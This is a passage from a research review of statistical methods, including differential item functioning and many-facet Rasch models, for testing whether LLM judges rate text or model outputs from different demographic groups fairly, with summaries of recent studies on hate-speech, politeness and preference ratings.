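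It gives no single answer in the earlier case where two criteria fell by 0.2 and two by 0.8, though, because every quality difference between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same sum. And if the judge underrates B on most criteria, the method will treat the bias as lower quality and flag the fair criteria instead. For short rubrics, outside ratings are much safer than any automatic choice of anchors.

Comparing many groups requires other methods. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, develops a penalised method to find the affected items and subgroups at the same time. In simulations, it detected small effects in particular subgroups that simpler penalties missed. The method could help when evaluators have few ratings from narrow combinations of age, race and gender.

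### Multiple tests and expert review

Testing four criteria across three pairs of tuned models and two sets of human ratings already requires 24 tests. If the tests were independent, a perfectly fair judge would have a 71% chance of at least one false flag at the 5% level.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dhar and colleagues used, limits the expected share of flags that are false. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position i with a threshold of 0.05 × i / (number of tests). They find the last p-value below its threshold and flag that criterion and all those before it. With p-values of 0.002, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so they flag the first three criteria. A family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false flag. With Bonferroni's, for example, evaluators would compare all four p-values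 with 0.0125 and flag only the first criterion. Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice for a first screening, and a family-wise correction makes sense if a flag leads directly to dropping a criterion.

A criterion flagged for DIF may not be biased. Cichrová and colleagues explain that DIF shows the item also measures a second quality, which may belong to the construct. If A's model gives more practical help than B's model when both are equally warm, a criterion about adapting advice could show DIF without being biased. Someone has to read the replies to determine whether that is the case.

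Reviewers should come from both populations and see pairs of replies that are in the same quality band but that the judge scored differently. Mixing in unflagged criteria and hiding which model each criterion favours would help, because people can usually explain a difference once they know its direction. If the reviewers trace the difference to dialect or length, neither of which the rubric mentions, it is fair to call the criterion biased.

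### How close existing studies come to testing a judge

No published study seems to have run a DIF test on a judge's rubric scores for group-tuned models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared people with chatbots as exam candidates. Six chatbots each took a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam 20 times. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each exam. According to two chemistry experts, the chatbots did relatively well on questions that required applying formal rules, and relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts analysed only the flagged questions and knew which side each one favoured, so their explanations are plausible but weakly tested. The exams had answer keys, so the study did not use an LLM judge.

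Zeinfeld and colleagues preferred logistic regression because Mantel–Haenszel seemed noisy and the two methods disagreed, but both reasons are weak. The two methods' lists give opposite directions for all 20 questions that both flagged, which looks like a reversed sign. Chemistry question 6 was answered correctly by 92% of students and in 48% of chatbot attempts, yet the Mantel–Haenszel list shows it as a chatbot advantage.

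To measure how often the tests flag items by chance, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and reran both tests 50 times. On the entrance exam, Mantel–Haenszel produced 67 false flags in 2,000 tests, or 3.4%, which is within the 5% expected at its significance level. Logistic regression produced none, but it had a stricter standard for effect size, requiring an increase in R² of 0.035. Such placebo runs take little effort, and evaluators of judges could copy them by randomly splitting one model's outputs into two "groups".

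In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to score 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal and found differential item functioning (DIF) in 13 prompts, using a strict family-wise cut-off. When they matched the models separately within direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one prompt was still flagged.

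One explanation is that the overall score mixes different behaviours, so models with equal totals could still behave differently. The other is that the narrower scores, which come from the same prompts as the test, absorbed real differences between the developers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second. They also can't tell whether the 13 flags came from the models' behaviour or from the judges, because they had no human ratings of the answers.

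A gap in averages isn't the same as DIF. In the same study, closed models passed 78% of the prompts and open models passed 51%, but no prompt showed DIF between the two groups at the strict cut-off.

Sunkavalli tested judges directly, but compared collections of essays instead of groups of writers. Five of 11 judges changed significantly in strictness relative to human raters between the Portuguese and English essays. The two collections differ in language, rubric and type of essay, and changing only the rubric on the Portuguese essays had effects of similar size. Neither collection records the writers' demographics.

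*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026) comes closest in design, but it is a technical disclosure with no results. The judge scores students' answers without access to group labels. Evaluators then match the answers on human ratings of competence, test for DIF, and check pairs of equally competent answers written in different dialects or registers. Synthetic evidence alone is not enough to certify the judge. The design grades DIF only when it harms the group of concern, so it could miss a judge that is too lenient with that group. To compare tuned models, evaluators would need to test for DIF in both directions and repeat the matching with each population's ratings.

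## Placing the judge and human raters on one scale

If people and a judge have scored overlapping sets of outputs, evaluators can go beyond DIF tests of single criteria and estimate how strict each rater is, and whether that strictness changes from one group's outputs to another's. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989 for exams marked by human examiners. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that frameworks for automated scoring treat a machine as one more rater, so evaluators have to check its strictness and fairness as well as its agreement with people.

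### The equation

The model describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring scores, such as a 3 and a 4:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives the output a score of k on the criterion, so the left side is the log of the odds of giving k instead of k − 1. Quality describes the output and is what evaluators want to measure. Difficulty describes the criterion and is higher when high scores on it are rarer. Severity describes the rater. Each step from k − 1 to k has its own threshold, since moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" may take more than moving from "neutral" to "agree". All four are in logits, and one extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

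Suppose a reply has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, the rater has a severity of 0.2, and the step between two adjacent scores has a threshold of 0. The log-odds of the higher score are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.0, so the rater picks it over the lower one 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 0.7 would pick it 62% of the time.

A severe rater gives lower scores, but the effect depends on what a high score means. In Sunkavalli's essay study, a severe judge gives students worse marks. On a hate-speech scale where higher scores mean more hateful, a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful and so lets more through.

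If two raters score the same output on the same criterion, subtracting one rater's equation from the other's leaves only the difference in their severity. That difference is the same whatever they are rating. Evaluators can therefore compare raters who saw mostly different outputs, as long as enough shared outputs link them.

As in factor analysis, the scale has no natural zero, so researchers must choose one. Sunkavalli set the severity of the pooled human scores to zero. Using the judges' average instead gave the same order of judges and the same 219-point range. However, a claim that a judge is stricter than people depends on using the human scores as the reference.

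### Letting severity vary

Giving each judge a single severity assumes that the judge is equally strict everywhere. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic when raters are biased towards particular subjects. In Sunkavalli's data, differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and judges' disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%.

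To find out whether such disagreements follow a pattern, researchers subtract one more term:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k − interaction(rater, condition)

The condition can be a criterion, a group of outputs or the group that a text is about. A positive interaction means the rater is stricter in that condition than its overall severity predicts. Testing whether the interactions are zero is a test for differential rater functioning.

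Interactions can be large even when overall severity looks right. In *Judging the Judges*, a conference abstract on school essays, an LLM was about as severe overall as the human expert, but it was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions. A judge like that could give lower scores to a group whose members write in a dialect, and checking its overall severity would not reveal the problem.

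Each interaction is the difference between the judge's severity toward one group and its average severity across groups. If a judge is too strict with every group by the same amount, all its interactions are zero and the excess appears in its average severity, so evaluators need to report both the interactions and the average.

### Nine LLMs on a human hate-speech scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol apply these models to LLMs that rate hate speech. They use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social-media comments on ten criteria. The scale comes from *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). Its criteria range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it dehumanises its target or calls for violence or genocide. Raters also judged directly whether each comment was hate speech.

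The researchers first fitted the model to the human ratings alone. They then asked nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same questions. They fixed the comments' scores and the criteria's difficulties at the estimates from the human ratings, and estimated only the LLMs' severities and the thresholds. For this step they used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each.

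All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human rater, which here means they called comments hateful more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.2 times those of a rater at zero, and Llama's were about 3.6 times. In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to call comments hateful less readily (r = 0.52).

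Severity also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the four least capable of the nine LLMs became significantly stricter. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by 46%. Asking each question in a separate prompt made little difference to most of the LLMs, but it lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. Evaluators should therefore estimate severity with the exact prompt they plan to use.

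Of the 90 interactions between an LLM and a criterion, 30 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce only about nine even at the 10% level. All nine LLMs were more likely to answer "yes" to the hate-speech question than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

Two comments illustrate the pattern. One told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. Only two of the nine LLMs found it dehumanising, compared with 65% of human raters. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both human raters and LLMs called it violent, but three quarters of the human raters and only one LLM called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs take the severe criteria more literally than people do, but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative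 language near a mention of a targeted identity. A platform using the same LLM could therefore block too much if it uses the general question and too little if it uses the severe criteria.

### Strictness by target

To test for bias between targets, the researchers used 5,990 comments. Four or more people had rated each comment, and at least three quarters of them had named the same group as its only target. The researchers estimated an interaction between each LLM and each of 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 interactions were significant.

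| Target of the comment | How the LLMs rated hatefulness, relative to their own overall severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine flagged it more readily |
| Jewish people | Most flagged it more readily |
| Gay people | Most flagged it less readily |
| Black people | More capable LLMs generally flagged it less readily, less capable ones more readily |

These results are strong evidence that LLMs' strictness depends on the target. The count of 82 doesn't measure how large the differences are, because with thousands of comments rated on ten criteria, even small interactions are statistically significant. The split over Black targets also suggests that replacing a judge with a more capable one may reverse a bias instead of removing it.

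The human raters, rather than the LLMs, may be wrong. Sachdeva and Boudol measure each LLM against the pooled human ratings, which is a test of shared-standard fairness. If the human raters as a whole underestimated hostility towards Muslims, an accurate LLM would appear too quick to flag it. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people rate comments about their own identity group differently, so a different mix of raters could have changed the baseline.

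The groups in this study are targets of speech, and people wrote all the comments, mostly in English. The study therefore doesn't show whether an LLM judge fairly scores models tuned to different populations. Sachdeva and Boudol say the same equations would apply to a judge of LLM outputs, but they don't test this.

### High agreement on a different scale

Sachdeva and Boudol refitted the model to the nine LLMs' ratings without fixing any parameters at values from the human ratings, so the scale came from the LLM ratings alone. The resulting comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores, high enough by the usual standards of validation that the LLMs could have replaced the human raters.

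But the criteria had different positions on the LLM scale. The mild ones were about as far apart as on the human scale, while dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart, and a comment had to be considerably more extreme before the LLMs endorsed these severe criteria. The two scales rank comments similarly, but a given score does not imply the same answers on both, so a cut-off chosen on one would not carry over to the other.

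On a working five-point scale, each threshold is higher than the one before it. The thresholds for the LLMs' ratings of dehumanisation, violence and genocide were also out of order. Suppose an option has a threshold of 1 and the next option up has a threshold of −1. For a comment whose quality minus difficulty and severity is 0, the rater would choose the first option 16% of the time and the options just below and above it 42% of the time each. The first option is never the most likely choice, whatever the comment.

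Agreement between the LLMs did not reveal this fault. On violence, their Krippendorff's α was 0.758, higher than the human raters' 0.697, but raters can agree well by jumping between the same distant options. Human raters' thresholds were also faulty on the genocide criterion, so the corpus's creators had already reduced it to two options. The remedy for an LLM judge is likewise to merge the options that do not work and refit the model.

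A judge can also agree well with human raters while relying on the wrong features. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, had 40 LLM judges score 3,032 comments from the same corpus. Chun placed each comment on six moral dimensions and estimated, for each of 50 target categories, how strongly each dimension predicted the human ratings and each judge's scores. For each judge and category, this gives two lists of six weights, one for the human ratings and one for the judge's scores. The angle between the lists shows whether the judge responds to the same concerns as people, and the average size of the differences between the weights shows whether it responds as strongly.

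Thirteen judges looked aligned in their median category, but 12 of them relied on the wrong concerns in at least one category. Noise alone could produce a similar result. If each category had a 5% chance of being misclassified because of noise, a judge with 50 independent categories would have a 92% chance of at least one failure, which matches the observed rate of 12 out of 13. But the commercial models' failures were concentrated in politics, which is harder to explain as noise. Chun also cautions that the six dimensions are a semantic probe, not a validated psychological scale.

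If Chun's distinction holds up, it affects what evaluators should do next, because rescaling the scores can correct a judge that responds to the right concerns too weakly but not one that responds to the wrong concerns.

### Whether the data should fit the model

The Rasch model has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that every rater responds equally strongly to quality. When the data fit badly, researchers in the Rasch tradition look for a problem with the criteria, the raters or the construct rather than adding the parameter. The graded response model instead lets the strength of the response vary.

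The advantage of the strict approach is the cancellation described above. If one judge's log-odds rise by 1 for each logit of quality and another's by 0.7, no single number describes how much stricter one is than the other. The disadvantage is that real judges differ in this way, and leaving this difference out of the model can make bias appear where none exists.

Suppose the weaker-responding judge treats all groups alike, and outputs from A's model average 0 in quality while those from B's model average 1. The judge's log-odds rise by only 0.7 between the two averages, but under the Rasch model they should rise by 1. The 0.3-logit shortfall would look like extra severity towards B. Some of the target interactions in the hate-speech study could have arisen this way if comments about some targets are more hateful on average than comments about others.

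*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* reviews generalised versions of the many-facet model that allow raters to differ in consistency. A sensible check is to give the judge its own discrimination parameter, the same for all groups, and see whether the group interaction remains.

Sunkavalli's essay data do not meet strict Rasch standards of fit. Infit, a common fit measure, divides the squared differences between actual and expected scores by the amount the model predicts. Values near 1 are ideal, and many researchers accept 0.5 to 1.5. Sunkavalli's values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were too predictable. The likely reason is a halo effect, in which a judge marks all five competencies from one overall impression, so the five scores aren't independent. Sunkavalli instead used the model as a description and confirmed the judges' order of severity with plain averages,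 which is reasonable when every judge has scored every essay.

Choi, Park and colleagues chose the flexible model in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* because they expected prompts to differ in how sharply they separate good outputs from bad. Their items are four slightly different versions of the same prompt. For seven judges, they measured how much the precision of the scores varied across the versions and what share of the variation in estimated quality was not due to estimation error. No judge met their standard on every criterion. GPT-4o passed three of the four criteria for news summaries but failed coherence.

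Choi and colleagues then compared each judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings, and interpreted some large differences between the two distributions as strictness or leniency. Their method seems poorly suited to detecting either. It sets average quality to about zero for each judge, so if a judge scored every output lower by the same amount, its thresholds would rise and its quality estimates would hardly change. They leave DIF to future work, suggesting it as a way to study judges' preferences for their own outputs or for longer ones.

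### Which cases people and judges find hard

Even after a statistical model accounts for quality, difficulty and severity, some scores remain far from its predictions. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied these gaps in SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 open LLMs, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted the many-facet model separately to the human and LLM ratings. For each summary on each criterion, they averaged the absolute differences between actual and expected scores and called the result residual hardness.

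The two groups' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.371 for summary quality but only 0.089 for residual hardness. Using the three human experts and the seven LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters raised the quality correlation to 0.688, but the hardness correlation was still only 0.092. So judges that rank summaries much as experts do can still struggle with different cases from those experts find hard. Noise may explain part of the low hardness correlation, since each human hardness value averages at most eight differences. Splitting the human raters into two halves and correlating their hardness values would show how high the correlation could be.

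The differences between criteria are more convincing. Cong and colleagues classed a case as hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's overall median. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the LLMs and 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Small models may be particularly weak at checking a summary against its source, so the pattern might not hold for the larger models that evaluators often use as judges.

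Residual hardness can't reveal bias against a group because it ignores whether the judge scored too high or too low. Evaluators who want to detect bias need the residual's sign. If the judge's scores are below the expected scores on average for B's outputs but not for A's, that is a rough version of the group interaction.

### Replacing the target with the tuned model

To test a judge of group-tuned models, evaluators can keep Sachdeva and Boudol's equation and change the condition. Instead of the identity that a comment targets, it becomes the rater group to which the model that wrote the output was tuned:

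log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k − interaction(judge, tuned group)

No published study appears to have fitted this version to a judge's scores. It requires the fully crossed design. Evaluators first fit the model to the ratings from population A and fix quality and difficulty at the resulting values. They add the judge's scores, estimate its severity, thresholds and interactions, and then repeat the whole procedure with B's ratings. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

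| Whose ratings fix quality | Judge's extra severity towards B's model | Odds of the higher score for B's outputs, relative to equally good outputs from A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.2 logits | 0.82 |
| Population B | 0.9 logits | 0.41 |

The judge is slightly too strict with B's model by A's standard and much too strict by B's. Someone who used its scores to compare the two models would seriously underrate the one tuned to B, by B's standard. If the claim is that the judge is fair by each group's own standard, the prompt should also specify in each run whose standard to apply.

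The two rows may be in slightly different units, because the size of a logit depends on how consistent the raters are. If B's raters are noisier, their quality estimates will be closer together. Converting the interactions into points on the original scale makes them easier to compare and explain.

Adding more judges can't replace the human ratings, because without them the model can estimate only how the judges differ from one another. If nine judges are all half a logit too strict with B's outputs and nothing fixes quality, the model will estimate B's quality half a logit too low and find no interactions.

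A judge that marks group B's outputs down on all criteria at once passes every test in multi-group factor analysis. Evaluators can detect this bias when human ratings fix the outputs' quality, because the lower scores then appear in the interaction between judge and group rather than as lower quality. Adding the criterion to that interaction shows whether the judge is stricter with B throughout or mainly on one criterion, such as tone.

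## Whose ratings current judges reproduce

Several studies use the shared-output layout to test which raters' ratings LLM judges match best. In nearly all of them, the judges rate comments, tweets and emails written by people, not the outputs of group-tuned models. Jha's study, the main one in which judges rate model outputs, divides raters by expertise rather than demographics.

### Judges with no profile in the prompt

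Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters: 11 pairs and one instruction-tuned model. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The models rated 1,992 tweets for intimacy, 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,718 workplace emails for politeness, all on five-point scales. The 43,402 human ratings came from 971 people in the DEMO dataset.

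The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave each of the five answers, and compared this distribution with a group's ratings of the same text. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many scale points it moves. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so the match is

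s = 1 − distance / 4

where 1 is a perfect match. For example, four men rated one comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the distance between them is 1, so s is only 0.75. Comparing averages would have missed the difference.

With no demographic information in the prompt, the judges matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 in s for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one scale point. Every model matched college-educated raters best when the three tasks were pooled. The gaps between men and women were below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. Age may matter more than this mixed result suggests, because in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for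 Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), people's politeness and offensiveness ratings differed more by age than by gender or education.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the pooled figures don't show. On politeness, all 12 instruction-tuned models matched college-educated raters most closely, but on offensiveness, nine of them most closely matched raters with a high-school education or less. The White–Black gap was also smallest on offensiveness, at 0.023, even though Black raters differed most from the average rater on that task. This may be because many of the judges, like Black raters, rated the comments more offensive than average, in which case the judges matched Black raters partly by accident.

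Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found a similar racial gap in two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the distance in scale points between each model's rating and each person's. The distance was 0.19 to 0.22 points greater for Black raters than for White raters on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points greater on politeness. The distance on offensiveness also grew by 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age. Gender had no significant effect, and demographics as a whole explained little of the variation.

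Schäfer and colleagues also found that the models' politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of the least educated raters. This result is weak because people who had not finished high school supplied only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings. The study also doesn't independently replicate the racial gap, because its human ratings come from the same dataset, POPQUORN, as the offensiveness and politeness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used. POPQUORN was designed to show how raters' backgrounds affect their ratings.

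### Sparse ratings, noisy ratings and different standards

A judge can match one group's ratings less closely than another's without having adopted the other group's standard. The first group may have fewer raters per text, or its members may agree less with each other.

Suppose half of the people in each of two groups would rate a comment 2 and the other half would rate it 3, and the judge predicts exactly this split. If many people from a group rate the comment, s is close to 1. If only one person does, the rating is either 2 or 3, the distance from the judge's prediction is 0.5, and s is 0.875. The judge is equally accurate for both groups, but its score is about 0.125 lower for a group with one rater per text. If the judge put all its probability on 2, its average s would be 0.875 however many people rated each text. Sparse ratings therefore lower the scores of judges that spread their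 probability widely, as base models do.

Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text and repeating the analysis 20 times. Most of the gaps for base models disappeared, and a few reversed. The gaps for instruction-tuned models shrank, but these models all still matched White raters better than Black raters. The number of raters therefore explains most of the 0.089 gap and part of the size of the 0.047 gap, but not the direction of the 0.047 gap.

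Using equal numbers of raters from each group does not remove noise within a group. If Black raters' scores had the same average as other raters' but varied more, they would tend to be further from the judge's, and both this check and the distances that Schäfer and colleagues measured would show a gap. The level of the ratings is better evidence that Black raters apply a different standard. They scored offensiveness about 0.2 points above the overall average on the five-point scale, and random noise would not consistently raise a group's ratings.

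*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful posts, to find which demographic gaps in alignment hold across datasets. Only the White–Black gap appeared in all five. The models matched women's ratings better in four datasets and men's in the fifth, and some of these differences were within sampling error.

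Some of the racial gaps look dramatic. On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with White raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters'. But White raters outnumbered Black raters six to one, and an average of many ratings contains less noise. The standard formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of raters per text and ρ is the correlation between two raters in the same group. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and the judge's true correlation is 0.75 with both groups. The observed correlation would be 0.47 with one rater per text and 0.68 with seven. POPQUORN has about eight ratings per comment, or roughly one from a Black rater and six or seven from White raters, so sparse ratings could explain most of the gap.

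Alipour and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which predicted whether a model and one person gave exactly the same rating. Demographics and dataset together explained little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015). Adding the difficulty of the text, the rater's general sensitivity, the rater's agreement with their own group and the rating itself raised this to 0.213. Even then, the odds of a match were 11% lower for Black raters than for White raters. If about 60% of ratings match, that is a gap of roughly three percentage points.

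This may be the best available estimate of the racial gap, but it could be too low. If Black raters find comments more offensive because they apply a different standard, controlling for sensitivity and for the rating itself removes part of the gap from the estimate.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) conclude, more reassuringly, that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They tested three models with three prompts each on four datasets and found that the favoured group changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN, but more with non-White raters on NLPositionality, a set of social-media posts that online volunteers rated for toxicity. The probability of agreeing with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference.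 Disagreement among the human raters was a much stronger predictor of the models' agreement with them than the raters' group was.

That is good evidence against a large, general bias towards majority groups. It is weaker evidence against a White–Black gap, because the study combined all non-White raters. In NLPositionality, where Asian raters outnumber Black raters almost three to one, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters. Sparse ratings probably explain some of the gap for Black raters, but combining them with Asian raters would hide whatever part is real.

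Together, these results make a small racial gap in rating offensive text fairly likely, but they don't support a general claim that judges share the standards of White, educated men.

### Asking a judge to rate as a member of a group

Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether adding a line to the prompt that gives the judge a race, age, gender or level of education moves its ratings closer to those of that group. This is the simplest way to tell a judge whose standard to apply.

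The profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they improved it for five, worsened it for five and left it unchanged for two. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was about zero, but it varied by group. When asked to rate as members of a group, these models matched White raters and men slightly better, but their match with Black raters fell by 0.033. On offensiveness, the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.087 for Black women, and 0.035 for both women and Asian raters.

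To see what went wrong, the researchers compared how far each profile moved the judges' average rating with how far the group's own ratings differed from the average rater's. The results are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Group's real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
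| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The Black profile moved the judges' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. The profile for women produced a difference where there was almost none, and the Asian profile moved politeness ratings the wrong way. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as the models applying a stereotype of each group rather than reproducing its actual judgments.

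The overshoot doesn't fully explain why the match with Black raters became worse. A judge that started at the overall human average would have gone from 0.052 too low for Black raters to 0.028 too high when given the profile, which is a closer match. The judges' ratings must therefore have been too high before the profile was added. This fits the finding that the more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became (r = −0.93).

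On politeness, by contrast, the judges' ratings averaged only 0.38, against 0.58 for humans, so profiles that raised the ratings usually improved the match. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the judges' ratings in the direction in which the group differed. An evaluator who measured only the match could wrongly conclude that the judge had learned each group's standard.

The evidence that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect comes from the 11 matched pairs of base and tuned models. Profiles improved the average match for every group in the base models, but helped some groups and hurt others in the tuned models. The base models' improvement was larger (0.032 instead of 0.014) when the researchers compared only the most likely answer with the most common human rating, so the models' spread-out predictions don't fully explain it. Larger models were no easier to steer. The comparison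 can't show which part of the tuning is responsible. It also can't separate the effect of tuning from that of prompt format, because the tuned models received chat-formatted prompts and the base models received plain text.

The split between groups also depends on the prompt's wording. In a second version of the prompt, the model stated its identity in a short interview. The match with Black raters fell again, by 0.035, but the match with every other group, including White raters, also fell. The lower match with Black raters is therefore a more robust finding than the higher match with majority groups.

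Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that giving a model a rater's profile had too little effect on its labels. They gave Solar, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, the profile of the person behind each of some 136,000 labels in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, including ideology, religion, education and income, and had it label the same posts. They then compared raters with and without each attribute, separately for each target of hate. Human raters differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations, and simulated raters in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both differed, the human and simulated differences were uncorrelated in direction and strength (r = −0.105).

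The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different outputs. Solar had to choose between hate, not hate and unsure, and a small change in its probabilities would often leave that choice the same. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the probabilities directly, so they could detect such changes. In both studies, the changes that profiles produced poorly matched how the groups really differ.

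### Political outlook and values

There is much less evidence on differences by political outlook, although Ali and colleagues compared models tuned to liberals and conservatives. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs and 34 crowdworkers label election posts for hate speech, conspiracy and other kinds of harmful content. The crowdworkers' ideology and party affiliation influenced their labels, but 34 people are too few to estimate reliably how well a judge matches raters from each party.

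*PoliticsBench* (2026), a benchmark of the political values that language models express, scores model outputs with three judges that had shown different leanings in its own tests: Grok-4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. The judges agreed closely (κ of 0.84 to 0.91). They also clearly separated a left-leaning, a balanced and a right-leaning control response, but placed the balanced one left of centre and scored the right-leaning one as more extreme than the left-leaning one.

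Agreement between judges with different leanings is therefore not enough to show that their scores are neutral. The three control responses can't show much about bias either, because the "balanced" response may have leaned left. Liberal and conservative raters would have to score the same responses to settle whether it did.

Reward models, which are closely related to LLM judges, learn to predict which replies people prefer, and developers use their scores to train other models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to American opinion-survey questions. The scores best matched the opinions of people from the South with less formal education. They were a relatively poor match for the opinions of people with more extreme political ideologies. Adding instructions to the prompt did not remove these biases.

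The political result may partly reflect how alignment was measured. People with extreme views often give similar answers, so a reward model that spreads its probability over several answers will match them poorly, whatever its own leaning. The same problem inflated the racial gaps in base models.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, found that models' judgments of what is legally reasonable were closer to those of older, White, male and more educated people. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined 25 questions, and strong demographic effects on single questions were rare. Elle's study and this one are about opinions rather than ratings of texts, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. Nobody appears to have grouped raters by their answers to a values questionnaire and then compared how well a judge matches each group.

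### Experts and crowdworkers judging chatbot replies

Jha used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of replies from six models. In 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

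These figures don't by themselves show that the two groups have different standards. If all four raters came from one population and each independently picked the better reply 80% of the time, two raters would agree on the better reply with probability 0.64 and on the worse one with probability 0.04. When both pairs agreed internally, they would choose opposite winners 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11% of the time. Noise could therefore produce a figure of about 9%. To rule that out, Jha would need to compare experts with other experts and crowdworkers with other crowdworkers in the same way.

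Jha then tested whether three open-weight judges agreed more with the crowd or the experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges leaned towards the crowd, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The table includes only pairs where the judge kept its preference when Jha reversed the order of the replies. With all pairs included, the differences fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals reached zero.

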